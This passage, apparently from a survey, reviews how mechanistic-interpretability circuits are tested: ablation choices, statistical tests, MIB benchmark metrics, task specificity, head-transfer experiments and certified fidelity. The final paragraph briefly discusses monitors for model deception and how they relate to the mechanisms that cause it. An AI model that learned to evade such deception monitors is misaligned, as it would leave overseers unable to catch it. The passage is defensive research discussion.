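Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Small, reasonable-looking changes often led to significantly different scores for the same circuit, so Miller and colleagues concluded that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. They noted that Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but measured faithfulness by ablating heads. The 87% score therefore tests the choice of heads but not the connections between them.

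Researchers can test a circuit by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean values. The choice is especially important for upstream members. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring lets the clean signal travel along connections outside the circuit. Restoring also makes many upstream members redundant in the test. If an upstream member A affects the output only through M, restoring M alone gives the same output as restoring both, so the test cannot show whether A belongs in the circuit.

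In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) infer from Miller and colleagues' results that a circuit can approximate the network well on average but poorly on individual prompts.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements about scores with statistical tests. Three of the tests hold a circuit to an ideal standard:

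- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once a researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full network.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing a connection that the researcher added at random.

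Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing docstrings (descriptions of functions in code) passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. The tests check whether the data contradict a perfect circuit, so with enough data, even a small imperfection leads to failure. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits they tested were far from random parts of the network. Their minimality test is the most relevant to upstream claims because it examines individual connections. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the IOI circuit mattered, but they tested heads instead of connections and chose a favourable K for each. In two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, removing 20% of the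 connections made little difference, so some arrows in published diagrams may be unnecessary.

### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits on shared tasks. A method ranks the network's components, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of increasing size taken from the top of the ranking:

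faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (intact − floor)

Here the floor is the performance after patching every candidate component. MIB reports two metrics, CPR, which is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD, which is the area between that curve and 1. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, better than the 1 for circuits that match the network's performance. CMD would be 0.5, because it penalises circuits that outperform the network.

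The choice between CPR and CMD affects the current ranking of methods. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) compared its method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from the benchmark. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the 12 combinations, against 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the network's performance, but its smallest circuits also recovered more of the behaviour.

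Neither summary tests the order of causes within a circuit. A method can do well on both by finding a set of components that works, even if a researcher then gets the causal order of those components wrong.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Faithfulness also does not show whether a circuit is specific to the task or made of components that the network uses for everything. Li and Subramani tested this and measured how stable circuits are across prompts. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top tenth of components by estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

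| Unit | Median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | Hardly |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | Mostly |

These figures come from estimating importance with integrated gradients. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

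The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. The overlap between their sets of heads and MLPs was 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did.

A necessity test can show that a task depends on an upstream component without showing what that component does. An early MLP that every task depends on will pass such a test for the IOI task, but that is no reason to think it detects repeated names.

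Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn necessity and specificity into two scores. Kill is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component:

kill = (intact − output with the circuit patched) / (intact − floor)

Net subtracts the harm to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

If patching a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on three others, the other three average 0.4, so the net score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means that patching the circuit damages other tasks more, on average, than the circuit's own task.

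In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. Methods also rank differently on faithfulness and kill. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in eight, but lost on kill in 12 and on net in 13. This is expected because Matryoshka Attribution is trained by patching everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner is trained by patching the circuit itself.

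Kill is a score for the whole set of patched components. When M is the only route to the output, patching M alone gives a kill of 1, and so does patching M together with any upstream component, even one that does nothing. Kill is evidence about the upstream components only if the researcher patches them without M.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

An upstream head can pass several tests of its own and still not do what the explanation claims. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

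1. Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. A probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
3. Restoring the head's own output after an ablation repairs the damage.
4. Moving its output to a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

For example, a first-layer head in Qwen2.5-7B matters for adding and subtracting clock times. It belongs to a set of five heads whose removal hurt performance on time arithmetic much more than on any other kind of prompt. After ablating the head, Quirke restored its output at the prompt's tokens, which repaired 82% of the damage.

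If the head carried the instruction to add, patching its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The patch raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the log-probability rose by 1.338 in a control where the source prompt required the same computation as the target. The head was evidently passing on general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. Without the control, the increase of 1.209 would have looked like a successful transfer of that instruction.

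All eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens failed the transfer test. They are upstream causes on the strict view, because changing them changes the answer. The further claim that each carries a particular instruction remains unsupported.

The negative result is limited because Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task family, and did not test whether MLPs or other groups of heads carry the instruction. In Qwen, transferring a known task signal raised success from 27% to 80% when the target prompt left the task open, but the same signal could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that the head carries no instruction.

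Other work shows that a head's importance can carry over to new prompts even if its exact output does not. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and selected eight heads that made its yes/no preference depend on the counts. They then asked the model which of two states was supported by more written reports. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. This supports the claim that the heads matter for both tasks, but leaves open whether they do the same thing in each.

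### What a certificate guarantees

Any of these scores is an estimate from a sample, and researchers often check the running average and stop when it looks good, which makes false successes more likely. Asiaee offers a remedy, certified interventional fidelity (CIF). The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. After each test, CIF gives an interval for the true average score. At the 95% level,

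P(the true average lies in every interval, at every sample size) ≥ 0.95

The guarantee covers all the intervals at once, so the researcher may check the results after every test and stop at any time. It still holds if the researcher concentrates tests where failures seem likely, as long as they reweight the results to match the stated distribution.

Estimating any such average takes a modest number of tests. If a researcher fixes the sample size in advance and uses the simplest formula, 738 tests are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. In Asiaee's experiments, CIF's more efficient intervals, which narrow when the scores vary little, needed about a tenth to a thirtieth as many tests as its simpler ones.

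Asiaee tested CIF on circuits for the IOI task by restoring the circuits' clean values in corrupted runs. A circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the clean behaviour, and CIF certified that it recovered at least 90% after 102 tests. The three name movers alone recovered 96.4%, and CIF certified that they recovered at least 90% after 110 tests.

A circuit with no upstream heads thus received the same certificate as one more than four times its size. The certificate is correct, because restoring the name movers does bring back the answer. But it certifies the average of the chosen score, which does not measure whether the circuit needs its upstream heads. Asiaee states that CIF solves the problem of estimating a quantity reliably, but does not address whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

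### Judging an explanation by its use

Because every score has such gaps, some researchers prefer to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. They add that the highest standard is a fair comparison with methods that don't use interpretability, and that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons by January 2025.

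In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, no longer expected faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models and recommended measuring how well techniques perform on practical tasks instead.

Usefulness is a demanding test, but a useful explanation can still be false. The work on editing facts showed that an edit can succeed at a place where the network does not store the fact. Whether a false or missing upstream claim matters depends on how the explanation is used.

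Knowing what the early components respond to may not matter for predicting the model's output on prompts that resemble the tested ones, but it does matter on a different kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Knowing only that the name movers copy names would not have been enough to predict this difference. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that their explanation does not cover everything the S-inhibition heads do on them.

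A developer who only wants to suppress or encourage a behaviour can also edit a model without making a claim about upstream causes. The developer can measure the effects of steering without knowing what normally sets the activations. Such a claim is needed to remove one cause of a behaviour and keep the others. For example, to stop a model from refusing requests that merely mention a demographic group, while it still refuses toxic ones, the developer has to find and edit the part that responds to the group.

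Monitoring needs the least causal evidence. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a probe may track a mere correlate, as long as the correlation holds on the data where people will use the probe, and they recommend testing it on data unlike its training set. A monitor for deception might flag both the features that respond to deception in a text and the mechanisms that make the model deceive. It would still help catch the deception, though with some false alarms. But a developer who wanted to stop the model from deceiving would have to intervene on the flagged components to learn which of them cause it.
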